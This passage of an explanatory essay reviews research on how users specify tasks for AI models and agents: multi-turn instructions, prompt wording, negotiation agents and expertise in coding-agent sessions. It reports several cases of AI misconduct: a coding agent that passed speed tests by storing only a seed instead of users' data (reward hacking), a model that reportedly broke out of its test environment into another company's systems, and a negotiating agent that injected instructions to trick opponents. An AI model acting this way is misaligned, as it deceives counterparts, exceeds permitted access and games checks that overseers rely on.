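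*TestJack* (2026), an audit of coding benchmarks, separates unstated requirements that most models meet from those that most models skip. It treats the first kind as requirements that a competent reader could infer from the request, and blames the request when models skip the second kind. But it also points out that an agent may recognise a requirement and still skip it. Training that rewards passing tests gives no credit for anything the tests leave out, and many harnesses include instructions to change as little as possible. In such cases, the accountant might have to state something that the model already knows.

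### Why listing everything can fail

The obvious remedy is to write every requirement into the prompt, but models may then miss some of them. Yang and colleagues tested prompts with up to 19 requirements. When a prompt stated only one, models met it 98.7% of the time on average. When it stated 19, GPT-4o met each one 85.0% of the time on average, and a smaller Llama model 79.7%. If misses were independent, GPT-4o would meet all 19 in about 5% of its answers, compared with 78% if it met each one 98.7% of the time.

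Some requirements conflicted. For example, making a product description easy to skim may mean breaking another rule about formatting. But many of the drops in performance involved no obvious conflict. GPT-4o became 81.3% less likely to use analogies and examples when that request was one of 19, and Yang and colleagues attribute this to a limited ability to follow many instructions at once.

Leaving some requirements out on purpose can therefore help. Yang and colleagues had a program search for the best subset of requirements to state, while still scoring the answers on the full set. With the smaller Llama model, this raised accuracy by 3.8% and shortened the prompts by more than 40%. The program tended to drop requirements about format, which models usually meet anyway. Newer models follow long instructions better, so the number of requirements at which leaving some out helps has probably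 risen a good deal since GPT-4o. But no model can satisfy two requirements that exclude each other, so somebody has to decide which one takes priority.

### Requirements that arrive one at a time

Many people state their requirements over the course of a conversation. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi et al., 2025) tested whether this works as well as stating them all at once. The study split each of 600 complete instructions into pieces, covering six kinds of task, including programming, database queries and school mathematics. One problem asked how long a boy would need to make 60 snowballs if he made 20 an hour and two melted every 15 minutes. In the split version, a simulated user first asked how long it would be before the boy was ready, then supplied the remaining facts one message at a time.

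By the end of the conversation, the model had received everything in the original instruction. Yet across 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, performance was 39% lower on average than with the complete instruction. Information lost in the splitting explains little of the drop, because models kept 95.1% of their original performance when they got the same pieces as a bulleted list in one message.

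Models went wrong mainly by answering too early. They filled the gaps with assumptions, produced a full solution, and kept relying on it after later messages had contradicted it. Their best attempts were only somewhat worse than before, but their results became much less consistent. Good and bad runs on the same instruction differed by about 50 points out of 100, so two people who explained the same job piece by piece could get very different results through luck alone.

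The problem has shrunk since then but persists. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on five models. When the requirements arrived one at a time, GPT-4o's score fell by about 19 points out of 100, and the much newer GPT-5.6 Luna's fell by about 14. Li and colleagues also replaced the models' earlier replies with the single word "Acknowledged" and had them answer the final message again. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, 303 of 595 failed conversations then succeeded, but 195 of 1,329 successful ones failed. A model's earlier replies can evidently mislead it, but they often contain something useful too.

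Training can reduce the loss in performance when users give requirements over several messages. *Found in Conversation* (2026) trained models to hold back a full answer during the early messages. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, rose from 44.7% to 71.7% on requirements given turn by turn. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) reports a similar loss in systems that look up documents before answering, but at least one model kept nearly all of its single-message performance. The loss looks more like a weakness of particular models than a permanent effect of conversation.

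Conversation with the user can even work better than a written brief. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, had agents negotiate in seven games, such as agreeing the price of a used car. Some agents received their user's preferences in writing, while others had to learn the same preferences from a simulated user, whom they could consult throughout. The agents that could consult a user earned 13.7% more on average. There was no gain when the user only gave replies like "I'll leave it to you", and about half the gain when the user took part only in an opening discussion.

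Part of that advantage may have come from a second opinion, because a capable model, GPT-5.6 Terra, played the user. The agents also misled the other side roughly twice as often when they had a user. Still, the written preferences set the value of every possible deal but gave no advice on how hard to bargain. A complete account of what somebody wants may therefore leave out useful guidance on how to get it.

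### The database that stopped storing data

A striking case of a missing requirement comes from the same project as the 8 GB memory budget. Liu and colleagues, mainly at UC Berkeley, had agents build key-value stores, which are simple databases that save a value under a name and return it on request. The agents repeatedly revised their code to make it faster, and tests checked that each request returned the right value.

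After about a dozen rounds without progress, one system became roughly six times faster. A human reviewer, surprised by the jump, read the code and found a random-number generator in the part that was supposed to look up saved data. The benchmark produced each test value by a fixed rule from its key and a small number called a seed. The agent's code kept only the 16-byte seed and recomputed the value whenever a test looked it up. Every answer was correct, so the system passed. But real data, such as a customer's address, can't be recomputed from a seed, so anyone who had used this database for real work would have lost their data.

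*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to distinguish two gaps. The requirement gap is the difference between what people want and what they have written down. In this case, nobody had written that a database must store whatever values its users supply. The model gap is the difference between the conditions that the tests assume and those in the real world. "Model" here means this set of assumptions, not a language model. The tests in this case assumed predictable values.

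Fixing one gap doesn't fix the other. Unpredictable test values would have exposed this shortcut, but the written requirements would still have omitted storage. Adding a storage requirement would have left the tests just as easy to pass with a shortcut. The accountant faces both gaps too. She leaves a requirement gap if she never says that disputed charges must stay on the list, and a model gap if she tests the script only on files from the firm's present bank and the firm moves to another in June.

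The database also shows where the five-requirement calculation is too optimistic. The calculation assumes that the model has a fixed chance of guessing each unstated requirement correctly. But an agent that tries one version after another and keeps the fastest will tend to find and drop whichever unstated requirement is limiting speed. Researchers call this reward hacking. Requirements that reduce speed therefore become the most likely to fail, even if the model would have met them on a single attempt with no pressure to be fast.

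Krentsel and colleagues argue that more automated reviewers would not solve the problem if they worked from the same incomplete documents. This is right about facts missing from those documents but less convincing about the database, because a reviewing model should know without being told that databases store data. Liu and colleagues added an agent that searches each design for such shortcuts and writes new tests when it finds one.

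They also apply the idea to a much more serious incident. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find the answers. Krentsel and colleagues count this partly as a requirement gap, because the task never said that solutions had to come from inside the environment. This stretches the notion of a missing requirement, since a student is expected to know not to break into the examiner's office even if the exam paper doesn't forbid it. For some requirements this widely shared, the remedy is a model that follows them by default, with security controls that work even if it doesn't, rather than a longer prompt.

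Both gaps can close when the task is narrow enough. Krentsel and colleagues give the example of a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers. It has only 65,536 possible pairs of inputs, and a single formula gives the right output for each, so someone can write the requirement completely and check every case. Even then, the requirement covers only the arithmetic, not how fast the circuit runs or how hot it gets.

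Mathematics comes close to this, but somebody still has to make sure the computer is checking the intended statement. Lorica (2026), in *One question I'd ask every team building agents*, describes a comparison between OpenAI's written proof about the equations of fluid flow and its version in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. In one place, the Lean version assumed more than the written proof did and so established a weaker result.

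### Whether wording still matters

Much popular advice about prompts concerns wording, such as being polite, being stern or offering a tip. Researchers at the Wharton School have tested several of these tricks. In *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o and a smaller version of it 198 difficult multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology. They asked each question 100 times with "Please answer the following question" and 100 times with "I order you to answer the following question".

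The wording could make a large difference on single questions. For GPT-4o, the two versions differed by 61 percentage points on one question and by 63 points in the opposite direction on another. These differences largely cancelled out over the whole set. Someone who tried both wordings on only one question could easily become convinced of a rule that would fail on the next.

Wharton Generative AI Labs' *Research and Insights* summarises later reports with similar results. Threatening a model or promising it money did not significantly improve its performance on hard benchmarks. Telling models to "think step by step" modestly helped those that don't reason at length before answering, but made their answers more variable. Models that already reason at length gained very little and took 20–80% longer.

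One change did matter in the first report. Meincke and colleagues removed the standard prompt's instruction to give the answer in a set form of words, and the share of questions answered correctly on all 100 attempts fell by 8.6 percentage points for GPT-4o and 12.1 for the smaller model. There was no clear difference in the share answered correctly on most attempts. An instruction about the form of the answer counts as specification by the test at the start of this section. But it contains no information about physics, so its effect on accuracy is odd, and the researchers expect the effect to vary with the model and the task.

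The bulleted lists in Laban and Hayashi's experiment support the same conclusion. Breaking an instruction into fragments and listing them changed nearly every sentence but reduced performance by only about 5%, and the stronger models generally lost less than the weaker ones. In *AM-Bench*, removing the goal reduced performance by 64 percentage points. The tasks and models differ too much for an exact comparison, but someone improving a prompt would do better to look for missing content than to polish the phrasing.

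### Requirements that people discover from a draft

People often don't know what they want before they ask, though all this advice assumes they do. Krentsel and colleagues note that people can judge a particular result more easily than they can state the rule behind their judgement. People also change their minds when they see something they hadn't considered. A manager who lets an agent handle refunds may not realise that large ones need human approval until the agent pays out a four-figure sum.

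The accountant might ask for the open items in date order, as she has always listed them by hand. When she sees sixty of them on the screen, she realises that her director will read only the first ten, and that the largest should come first. This requirement occurred to her only when she saw the draft, so she couldn't have included it in the first prompt, however careful she was. An agent's questions might have helped her think of it earlier, but only if one of them had made her picture the finished list.

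This is less of a problem now that work can be done quickly and cheaply. When a script took a programmer two weeks, a client who changed her mind after seeing it had wasted most of the money. An agent can produce a rough version in minutes, and she can use it to find out what she wants.

Laban and Hayashi also tried giving the requirements piecemeal and then restating them all at the end of the conversation. On four of their tasks, this raised GPT-4o's score from 59.1 to 76.6, but the model scored 90.9 when it got the same requirements in a single opening message. If her model has this weakness, she may do better to start a new conversation with a request that includes what she has learned from the draft.

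This works only if she can throw the draft away. She can discard a list of payments, but not forty emails that an agent has already sent to suppliers. Krentsel and colleagues recommend that the agent take only reversible actions when nobody is available to settle an open question.

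## Does it matter who writes the instructions? Experiments that hold the model fixed

Researchers can delete a sentence from a prompt to measure how much it affects the result, but this doesn't tell them how often people would have left it out. To find that out, they have to let people write the instructions. Records of ordinary use contain millions of instructions, but they're hard to interpret. If one accountant gets better scripts than a colleague, she may have described the task better, or she may have had an easier task or a better model.

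An experiment can rule out the last two explanations by giving everyone the same job and the same model. Any difference in the results then comes from the people, their instructions or chance. Chance matters because a model can respond differently to the same prompt, so careful experimenters run each prompt several times. The drawback is that participants spend a few minutes on a job somebody else chose, so the researchers have already done most of the problem framing.

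### Copying a picture in words

In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) asked how much of the benefit of a better model depends on people changing what they write. In December 2023 they showed each participant one of 15 pictures and asked them to write prompts that would make an image generator reproduce it. Participants had 25 minutes to write at least ten prompts. They earned $4, and another $8 if their best image was among the top fifth. The analysis covers 1,893 people.

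The researchers randomly gave people either DALL-E 2 or DALL-E 3, two long-outdated OpenAI image models, without telling them which one they had. A program scored how closely each image resembled the target, and the scores were averaged over ten images per prompt.

People using DALL-E 3 made closer copies than people using DALL-E 2, and their prompts were 24% longer. The extra words seem to have been description rather than padding. To separate the effect of the model from the effect of the prompts, the researchers ran both groups' prompts on both models. The table shows the gain in similarity relative to DALL-E 2 users' prompts run on DALL-E 2.

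| Who wrote the prompts | Run on DALL-E 2 | Run on DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 users | 0 | +0.0084 |
| DALL-E 3 users | +0.0020 | +0.0164 |

Writing Q for the quality of the images, Jahani and colleagues split the total gain like this:

Model effect = Q(new model, old prompts) − Q(old model, old prompts) = 0.0084

Prompting effect = Q(new model, new prompts) − Q(new model, old prompts) = 0.0079

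The model effect accounts for 51% of the gain, and the prompting effect accounts for just under half. (Their sum differs from the total by 0.0001 because of rounding.)

These shares depend on the order of the two changes. If the prompts change first, while people still have DALL-E 2, the new prompts add only 0.0020, which could easily be chance. The new model then adds 0.0144, or 88% of the total. Both calculations are correct, and they differ because the detailed prompts helped only with a model that could follow the detail. The well-known figure of half therefore applies to someone who gets a new model and keeps using old prompts, and doesn't measure how much prompting matters in general.

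The estimate is also rough. The reported p-value for the prompting effect, 0.024, implies that the true share could plausibly be anything from under a tenth to about nine tenths. The whole gain from DALL-E 3 was about a fifth of a standard deviation, so results varied much more within each group than between the two.

A third group used DALL-E 3 while GPT-4 rewrote their prompts without telling them. They lost 58% of the benefit of the newer model, because GPT-4 often added irrelevant details or slightly changed the meaning. But GPT-4 had only the prompt, while the participants could see the target image, so their advantage need not have involved any special skill. A current model given the target image might well describe it better than most people would.

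### Why a better model can shrink the advantage of skill

Jahani and colleagues also offer a small theory of skill, and its prediction is the opposite of the one in *Bicycles for the Mind*. They suppose that quality depends on the model's capacity θ, the user's skill s and the user's effort x:

Q = 1 − e^(−θsx)

Quality can approach 1, a perfect copy, but never exceed it. If each unit of effort costs k, and people choose the amount of effort that suits them best, they end up with

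Q* = 1 − k/(θs)

If k = 0.1 and the model's capacity is 0.4, a user with skill 0.5 reaches 0.5 and a user with skill 1 reaches 0.75. With a model of capacity 0.8, they reach 0.75 and 0.875, so the gap between them halves from 0.25 to 0.125.

In *Bicycles*, better tools widen the gap because people who judge opportunities well keep finding more of them, whereas copying a picture has an end point. Many jobs fall somewhere in between. Writing a reconciliation script is probably closer to copying a picture, since there is little to gain once the list has every open item with the right explanation.

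As the theory predicted, weaker performers gained more from the better model. The theory also predicted that skilled users would gain more from changing their prompts, but the experiment found no clear sign of this.

### When the agent can check its own code

Unlike an image generator of 2023, which produced a picture and stopped, an agent can check its output and try again, and this changes how much the prompt matters. Galiani, López and Sosa (2026), in *AI Agents and Prompt Engineering in Econometric Coding*, gave models 40 statistical programming tasks. They varied whether the prompt contained an example, and whether the model only wrote the script or could also run and revise it.

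Letting Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Luna run the script raised success from 79% to 97%. The example made less difference to the agent than to the chatbot, which makes sense if the agent can get much of the same information from error messages.

Galiani and colleagues found that the agent removed almost all the failures in which a script crashed or left out results, but only about half of those in which the script ran and returned a wrong value. So when a badly written prompt leads to a problem that the computer will report, it probably does less harm than it used to. But the accountant's script ran without an error message while losing track of a disputed £240 charge.

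The researchers wrote these prompts themselves, though, so the study can't show how much difference it makes who is asking.

### Patients who leave things out

The largest gap between a model alone and the same model with a user comes from medicine. In *Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 members of the UK public written medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and what to do, such as calling an ambulance or seeing a GP. Some could consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, all from 2024. A comparison group used any source they liked.

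When the researchers gave the models the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better than the comparison group.

Users often left out symptoms that the models needed, which is underspecification. The models often mentioned a correct condition alongside wrong ones, and users then failed to pick out the correct one. This is a failure of verification, which is hard to avoid when people ask because they don't know the answer.

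The AI-alone score of 94.9% depends partly on the work of the doctors who wrote the scenarios, so it doesn't necessarily mean that the users ruined a good result. Someone with a headache has no such clear written account to give the model. The participants were also reading about an imaginary illness, and a person in real pain might describe it more fully, or less.

Bean and colleagues found that conversations with simulated patients didn't predict these failures. This is a reason for caution about the experiments by Laban and Hayashi and by Pan and colleagues, which used models to simulate the users. A simulated user with the relevant facts in its prompt is unlikely to leave one out.

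A good doctor asks questions rather than relying on the patient to volunteer everything. A disagreement between two bargaining experiments also centres on whether a model's questions can make up for differences in how well people explain themselves.

### Selling the same car with different instructions

In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), Imas, Lee and Misra asked people to write instructions for agents that would haggle over a used 2020 Toyota Camry. If there was no deal, the seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could buy one from a dealer for $22,000. Any price in between would leave both better off, with $4,000 to divide.

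Each participant in the agent experiment wrote one set of instructions for a buyer's agent and another for a seller's. Their bonus depended on how much of the $4,000 their agents won. They saw good and bad examples and could run as many practice negotiations as they liked before submitting. In the human experiment, other participants haggled directly with each other over the same car. *Human Heterogeneity in Agentic Markets*, a summary by eLLMo, a company that sells simulated customers, reports 299 people in the agent experiment and 304 in the human one.

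Although everyone had the same goal and the same facts, the agents' results were at least as spread out as those of the human negotiators. eLLMo reports that the variance was 16.5% higher. If only the goal and the facts mattered, the agents should have reached similar prices, apart from random variation.

One reason seems to be that people like to split the difference. According to eLLMo, about 35% of the human deals divided the money equally, compared with about 14% of the agents' deals. Imas said in an Empiricrafting interview, *Demand Collapse, Bargaining with Machines, and Behavioral AI Economics*, that agents didn't follow this norm on their own. A few participants told their agents to finish at 50/50, and those agents did.

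The researchers had each agent face many opponents to see whether some authors' agents did consistently better. Bronevetsky (2026), in notes on a talk by Imas, reports that 73% of the variation in results was associated with who wrote the prompt. In the slides for the work, Imas and colleagues attribute about 16.9% to the authors' measured characteristics. Numerical summaries of the prompts' text accounted for 63%. These figures overlap because an author's personality affects the results by affecting the text, so they shouldn't be added together.

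The 73% isn't a clear measure of skill. Each author wrote only one set of instructions per role, so the experiment can't distinguish a good author from one who happened to write a good prompt that day. To do so, it would have needed the same people to write again a week later. The 16.9% is more clearly about the person, but it is much smaller.

Unexpectedly, gender helped to predict the results even though the agents had no information about their authors. eLLMo reports that women did worse than men when selling in person, but women's selling agents did better than men's.

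### Machine fluency and specification hazard

*Agentic Interactions* introduces the term "machine fluency" for the ability to instruct an agent to pursue one's objective effectively. This is close to AI fluency, but the experiment's results also reflect knowledge of bargaining. Someone who has sold a dozen cars may know to open high and concede slowly, and can put that in the instructions without knowing anything about language models.

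MIT Sloan gives examples of both kinds of knowledge from a competition between negotiating agents. The overall winner worked through its goals, its possible concessions and the other side's priorities before making an offer, as books on negotiation recommend. One of the agents best at claiming value for itself tried to trick its opponents into revealing private information by inserting instructions for them to obey. That trick exploits a weakness of language models, and a human opponent would probably have seen through it.

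The other new term, "specification hazard", is the risk that an AI agent will fill the gaps in its instructions badly. The term comes from the economics of contracts. Employment contracts have gaps because employers can't foresee every situation, so employers use pay and bonuses to encourage people to fill those gaps in the employer's interest. Bonuses don't work on an AI agent. The prompt is the whole contract, and the agent fills its gaps according to objectives that the user can't inspect. For example, a seller's agent told to "get a good price without wasting anyone's time" might give away $1,500 to finish in two rounds. The seller would see a completed sale at a plausible price and might never learn of the loss.

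Specification hazard is what a user stands to lose from an underspecified request. In a negotiation, the other side gains whatever the user loses, so a better-instructed opponent increases the hazard.

Imas describes the study as an "existence proof" that instructions can widen the spread of outcomes, not as a forecast. Andrey Fradkin, one of the interviewers, objected that people will use specialist bargaining agents for such jobs, and that these will depend less on how their instructions are worded. Imas agreed that designers could avoid much of the effect.

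### Project Deal

The results of Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) suggest the opposite. In December 2025, 69 employees in Anthropic's San Francisco office let Claude buy and sell their belongings, with a budget of $100 each. Claude first interviewed each person for under ten minutes about what they wanted to buy or sell, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. The answers shaped the instructions for that person's agent, and after that nobody could intervene. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, including one in which an agent bought a man the same snowboard he already owned. People then exchanged the actual goods.

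Anthropic ran the market four times, though only one run counted. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's leading model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model.

In the mixed markets, people with Opus, the better model, completed about two more deals than people with Haiku. Comparing sales of the same item, Anthropic estimates that Opus earned $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, when the median price was $12. In one case, the same buyer paid the same seller $38 for a broken folding bike when Haiku was selling and $65 when Opus was.

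Bargaining style had no detectable effect. Some employees wanted their agents to be nice to colleagues, and others asked for hard bargaining and low opening offers. Anthropic used Claude to classify employees by whether they had asked for aggression in their interviews. Aggressive sellers were not significantly more likely to sell an item, and aggressive buyers didn't pay significantly less. Aggressive sellers did get about $6 more per item sold, but their asking prices averaged about $26 higher. After Anthropic adjusted for this, the difference was about $1 and could have been chance.

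The agents did act on their instructions. One employee asked for the style of an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, and the agent kept to that style while haggling over a bike.

People hardly noticed which model they had. They rated the two models' deals as equally fair. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku. Someone with the weaker model might therefore blame bad luck or their own instructions for a worse result that the model caused.

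### Why the two experiments disagree

Anthropic acknowledges the tension with the car experiment. The two studies disagree about the effect of better models as well as prompts. Imas and colleagues report that better models made little difference, while Anthropic found that they mattered most.

The interview could explain part of this. In the car experiment, if a participant wrote two vague lines, those were the instructions the agent bargained with. In Project Deal, Claude could ask a vague person what they meant, and people who write badly may still answer questions well. If so, the interview would have evened out the instructions before bargaining began, leaving the model as the main remaining difference. But Anthropic had no group that wrote its own instructions, so this is a guess.

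The two studies also measured different things. Imas and colleagues compared whole playbooks, including opening offers, concessions and when to walk away. Anthropic tested one feature, aggression, and adjusted for asking prices. But an asking price is also an instruction, arguably the most important one a seller gives. If ambitious prices brought in the extra $6, instructions did matter, and adjusting for price hid their effect. The aggressive sellers may equally have earned more because they owned better things. We can't tell which explanation is right, because Anthropic didn't assign prices or styles at random.

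Project Deal was also much better at detecting the effect of the model than the effect of style. It could compare the same ruby sold by Haiku and by Opus, but to study style it had to compare different people selling different things. Aggressive buyers paid an estimated $0.56 more, but the p-value of 0.778 implies a margin of error of roughly $4 either way, a range that includes a saving as large as the one from having Opus. Aggression and Opus had similar estimated benefits for the chance of selling an item, at 5.2 and 6.6 percentage points, and neither was statistically significant. The lack of a significant effect here means only that 69 people were too few to detect one of ordinary size.

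Those 69 people were also unusual because they worked at an AI company and had volunteered to let an AI sell their possessions. Most of them presumably knew how to talk to Claude, so they may have differed much less in machine fluency than members of the public would. They were also selling to colleagues for small sums.

Differences between the markets may matter. The car's buyer and seller had only each other to bargain with and $4,000 to divide, so a stubborn agent could gain a lot. In Project Deal, a seller could turn to other buyers, and competition limits what either side can gain by being stubborn. When Opus sold the ruby, several interested parties bid the price up.

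The benefit of a better model may depend on whether the other side has it too. If both sides of the car negotiation got the upgrade, their gains could cancel out. In Project Deal, Opus sellers got an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers but only $18.63 from Opus buyers. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes a study with a similar pattern, in which weaker selling agents lost up to 14% of their profit compared with negotiations between equally capable agents.

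My judgement can't settle this, but Project Deal's design gives much stronger support to the claim that the model matters than to the claim that instructions don't matter.

### Stating a preference or showing it

Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, compared written instructions with examples of past choices, using the same model for both. They asked 267 American adults to choose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, such as a safe small prize or a risky large one, and then to write a prompt explaining their preferences. Claude Opus 4.5 predicted each person's choices in 13 new pairs, once from their prompt and once from their earlier choices.

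The copy with the prompt was right 71% of the time, and the copy with the choices was right 74% of the time. The difference is statistically reliable but small, less than half a question out of 13. With only two earlier choices, the second copy was as accurate as the one with the prompt.

When an AI in the participants' position wrote the prompts instead, the predictions were about as good as those based on choices. The information could evidently be put into words, but many people had trouble finding the right ones. This makes it more plausible that Claude's interviews evened out the instructions in Project Deal, although a lottery involves none of the local facts that an accountant or a patient might forget to mention.

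People were also poor judges of their own instructions. About half communicated better through choices, about a quarter communicated better through prompts, and the rest showed no difference. When asked which copy should act for them, they picked the better one no more reliably than chance.

### An experiment that could decide

A better test would give several hundred members of the public the same item to sell, with the same reserve price. Each person would write a playbook and be interviewed, in random order, and the model would turn the interview into a second playbook. A strong model and a weak one would then run both playbooks many times against the same set of opponents. An instruction containing only the prices would show what each model achieves with almost no help.

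If the interviews explain the disagreement, results should vary widely from person to person when people write their own playbooks, and much less when the playbooks come from interviews. If results vary just as widely with both, it is more likely that Project Deal tested too narrow a feature on too few people. The researchers could check this directly by adding a demand for hard bargaining to a random half of the playbooks. Asking everyone to write a new playbook a week later would show how much of the 73% comes from the person and how much from the prompt they wrote that day.

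Some participants should also be able to step in during the bargaining. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) points out that studies in which people write a prompt and then leave the agent to negotiate leave out how much control users keep in practice. A seller who sees the agent give away $500 in its first reply can correct an instruction that no interview would have improved.

The average result would matter as much as the spread, because an interview might narrow the differences between users either by helping people who write badly or by replacing an expert's unusual strategy with a standard one. The customer-support assistant seems to have done a little of both.

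## Domain expertise: how far success depends on knowing the subject

Everyone who wrote instructions for the used-car negotiation had the same facts about the car. In ordinary work, people differ in how much they know about the subject, and this can affect what they ask for and which mistakes they notice.

Domain expertise is knowledge of the subject of a particular task, whatever the person's job title. A senior engineer asking their first question about the programming language Rust is therefore a beginner at that task. An accountant working on an accounting task is an expert at it, even if she has never used Python.

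Goedecke (2026) argues in *LLMs reward expertise* that domain knowledge is the most important skill in prompting, and would rather know a particular codebase well than understand software deeply in general. A developer who knows the codebase can ask an agent why it is building something that already exists.

Goedecke's main example is a conversation between the mathematician Terence Tao and ChatGPT about a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra. Tao wrote short messages, objected when an answer looked too complicated, and nearly always chose the next step himself. ChatGPT also answered Tao more concisely than it answers Goedecke on mathematics, and Goedecke attributes this to the signs of expertise in Tao's messages. If that is right, experts get better answers and are also better at judging them. But a single conversation with one of the world's leading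 mathematicians is weak evidence of how much expertise helps most people.

### 400,000 sessions with a coding agent

The main evidence comes from Anthropic, which analysed about 400,000 sessions that about 235,000 people had with its coding agent, Claude Code, between October 2025 and April 2026. The study covers only interactive sessions, in which the person and the agent take turns. To protect privacy, Anthropic had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, read and rate the transcripts, and no researcher read individual ones.

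The model rated each user's expertise at the task on a five-point scale from novice to expert. It based the rating on how precisely users framed their directions, what they asked Claude to check, and whether the user or Claude tended to correct the other.

The study measured success in two ways. For "judged success", the model decided from the whole transcript whether the person had done what they set out to do. "Verified success" also required at least one piece of hard evidence, such as passing tests, a saved version of the code that matched the work, or the user's explicit confirmation. A separate rating covered signs of failure, such as error messages, repeated attempts and complaints. Sessions with strong signs of failure counted as having hit trouble, though some still ended well.

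If the accountant lists her matching rules, asks the agent to check the payments dated 31 March and points out the missing bank charge, the model will probably rate her an expert. The session counts as a verified success if she then writes that the corrected script works. If she leaves without commenting, and the agent has neither run tests nor saved a version of the code, the session can count only as a judged success, even though the script is the same.

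### Who makes the decisions

The model also listed the meaningful decisions in each session and assigned each one to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions but only 20% of the execution decisions. A typical session had about four exchanges, and Claude took around ten actions per prompt, such as reading a file or running a command. When Claude made more than 80% of the planning decisions, it took about 16 per prompt.

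Experienced developers describe a similar division. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt, 2026) examines what four well-known early adopters wrote about their work in 2025. All four settled the purpose, limits and criteria for success before delegating anything. Agents might draft a specification or suggest alternatives, but the developers kept the decisions about architecture and technology. In a 2026 survey of other practitioners, Ververs and colleagues found that agents had become much more involved, while people remained accountable for the result.

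The 70% figure measures who made the decisions, but not who would have made them better. Users make at least one planning decision just by typing a request, and a count gives a trivial choice the same weight as a crucial one. The count may also miss decisions that nobody mentioned. If the accountant's script keeps running when the bank's file is incomplete, the agent has in effect decided what to do with incomplete files, but a model reading the transcript might not count that decision.

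### How much expertise helped

Sessions with more expert users succeeded more often by every measure Anthropic used. A session counts as "abandoned" if it failed without the agent writing any code.

| Outcome | Novices | More expert users |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success, all sessions | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and above) |
| At least partial success, all sessions | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate and above) |
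| Verified success after hitting trouble | 4% | 15% (experts) |
| At least partial success after hitting trouble | 60% | 80–81% (intermediate and above) |
| Abandoned after hitting trouble | 19% | 5–7% (everyone else) |

Experts also got more work out of each prompt. A typical expert prompt led to 12 actions and 3,200 words of output, compared with five actions and about 600 words for a novice. So experts succeeded without managing the agent more closely. They could leave it to work for longer, perhaps because their instructions gave it more information.

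Most of the gain came from reaching an intermediate level of expertise. Moving from novice to intermediate added at least 13 percentage points to the rate of verified success, and moving beyond intermediate added at most five. For partial success, moving beyond intermediate added at most one point. Someone who wants better results from an agent may therefore need only a working knowledge of the subject.

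Part of this levelling-off may come from the study measuring success against what each user had set out to do. Suppose one accountant asks for a script that lists unmatched payments, and a more expert colleague asks for one that also catches invoices paid twice. If both get what they asked for, both sessions count as successes, although the second script is more useful. The study allowed for the estimated value of the task, but only roughly. A success rate can't measure the further improvements that give the best judges their advantage in *Bicycles for the Mind*.

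### Coding background

A professional background in software made less difference than expertise in the task. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for those in other occupations. For at least partial success, the figures were 89% and 88%. Each of the ten largest occupational groups came within seven points of the software group, and managers did slightly better. One would expect this if the agent substitutes for the ability to write code.

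However, these shares of sessions don't account for task difficulty, so a lawyer's simple script counts the same as an engineer's difficult one. Lawyers who choose to use a coding agent are also unlikely to be typical lawyers. The model could infer an occupation in only about 70% of sessions, from clues such as file names and the documents users mentioned.

The managers' result has at least two possible explanations, both of which Anthropic mentions. Managers may be good at directing an agent because they are used to directing people. Or they may be more likely to say when they are satisfied, which counts as evidence of success.

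### Does expertise explain the success?

The study can't fully separate expertise from specification, because the model inferred expertise partly from how precisely users framed their directions. If two accountants know the same things, but one writes out the matching rules and the other types "reconcile March", the model would probably rate the first as more expert. If her session went better, the reason could be her instructions rather than her knowledge, and a less knowledgeable colleague might do as well by copying them.

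The measures of expertise and verified success also overlap. The expertise rating depends partly on what users ask Claude to check, and passing tests count as evidence of success, so a user who asks Claude to run the tests may raise both ratings. A user who thanks Claude for a working script can also turn a judged success into a verified one.

Suppose, for example, that novices and experts both succeed in 60% of their sessions, but half of the experts' successes leave hard evidence in the transcript and only a quarter of the novices' do. Verified success would then be 30% for experts and 15% for novices, close to the real figures, even though both groups succeeded equally often.

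Habits like these can't explain everything, because partial success requires no hard evidence, and 23% of novice sessions didn't achieve even that, compared with 8 or 9% of sessions at the intermediate level and above. But the same model rated both expertise and success from the same transcripts, so it may have rated some users as more expert because their sessions went smoothly.

Anthropic reduced some of these problems by comparing sessions that involved the same kind of work on the same subject, at a similar estimated value and in the same month. It also compared software professionals with each other, and everyone else with each other. This makes it much less likely that experts did better only because they chose easier tasks or had newer models. These comparisons don't reduce the overlap between the ratings, because two users with identical tasks can still differ in how precisely they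 write. They also don't account for other advantages experts may have, such as a project that already has a good set of tests.

The comparison of troubled sessions could understate the value of expertise. Experts run into trouble less often, and Anthropic estimates that the tasks in their troubled sessions are worth about twice as much, on average, as those in novices' troubled sessions. Experts therefore seem to get stuck on harder problems, yet they recover more often.

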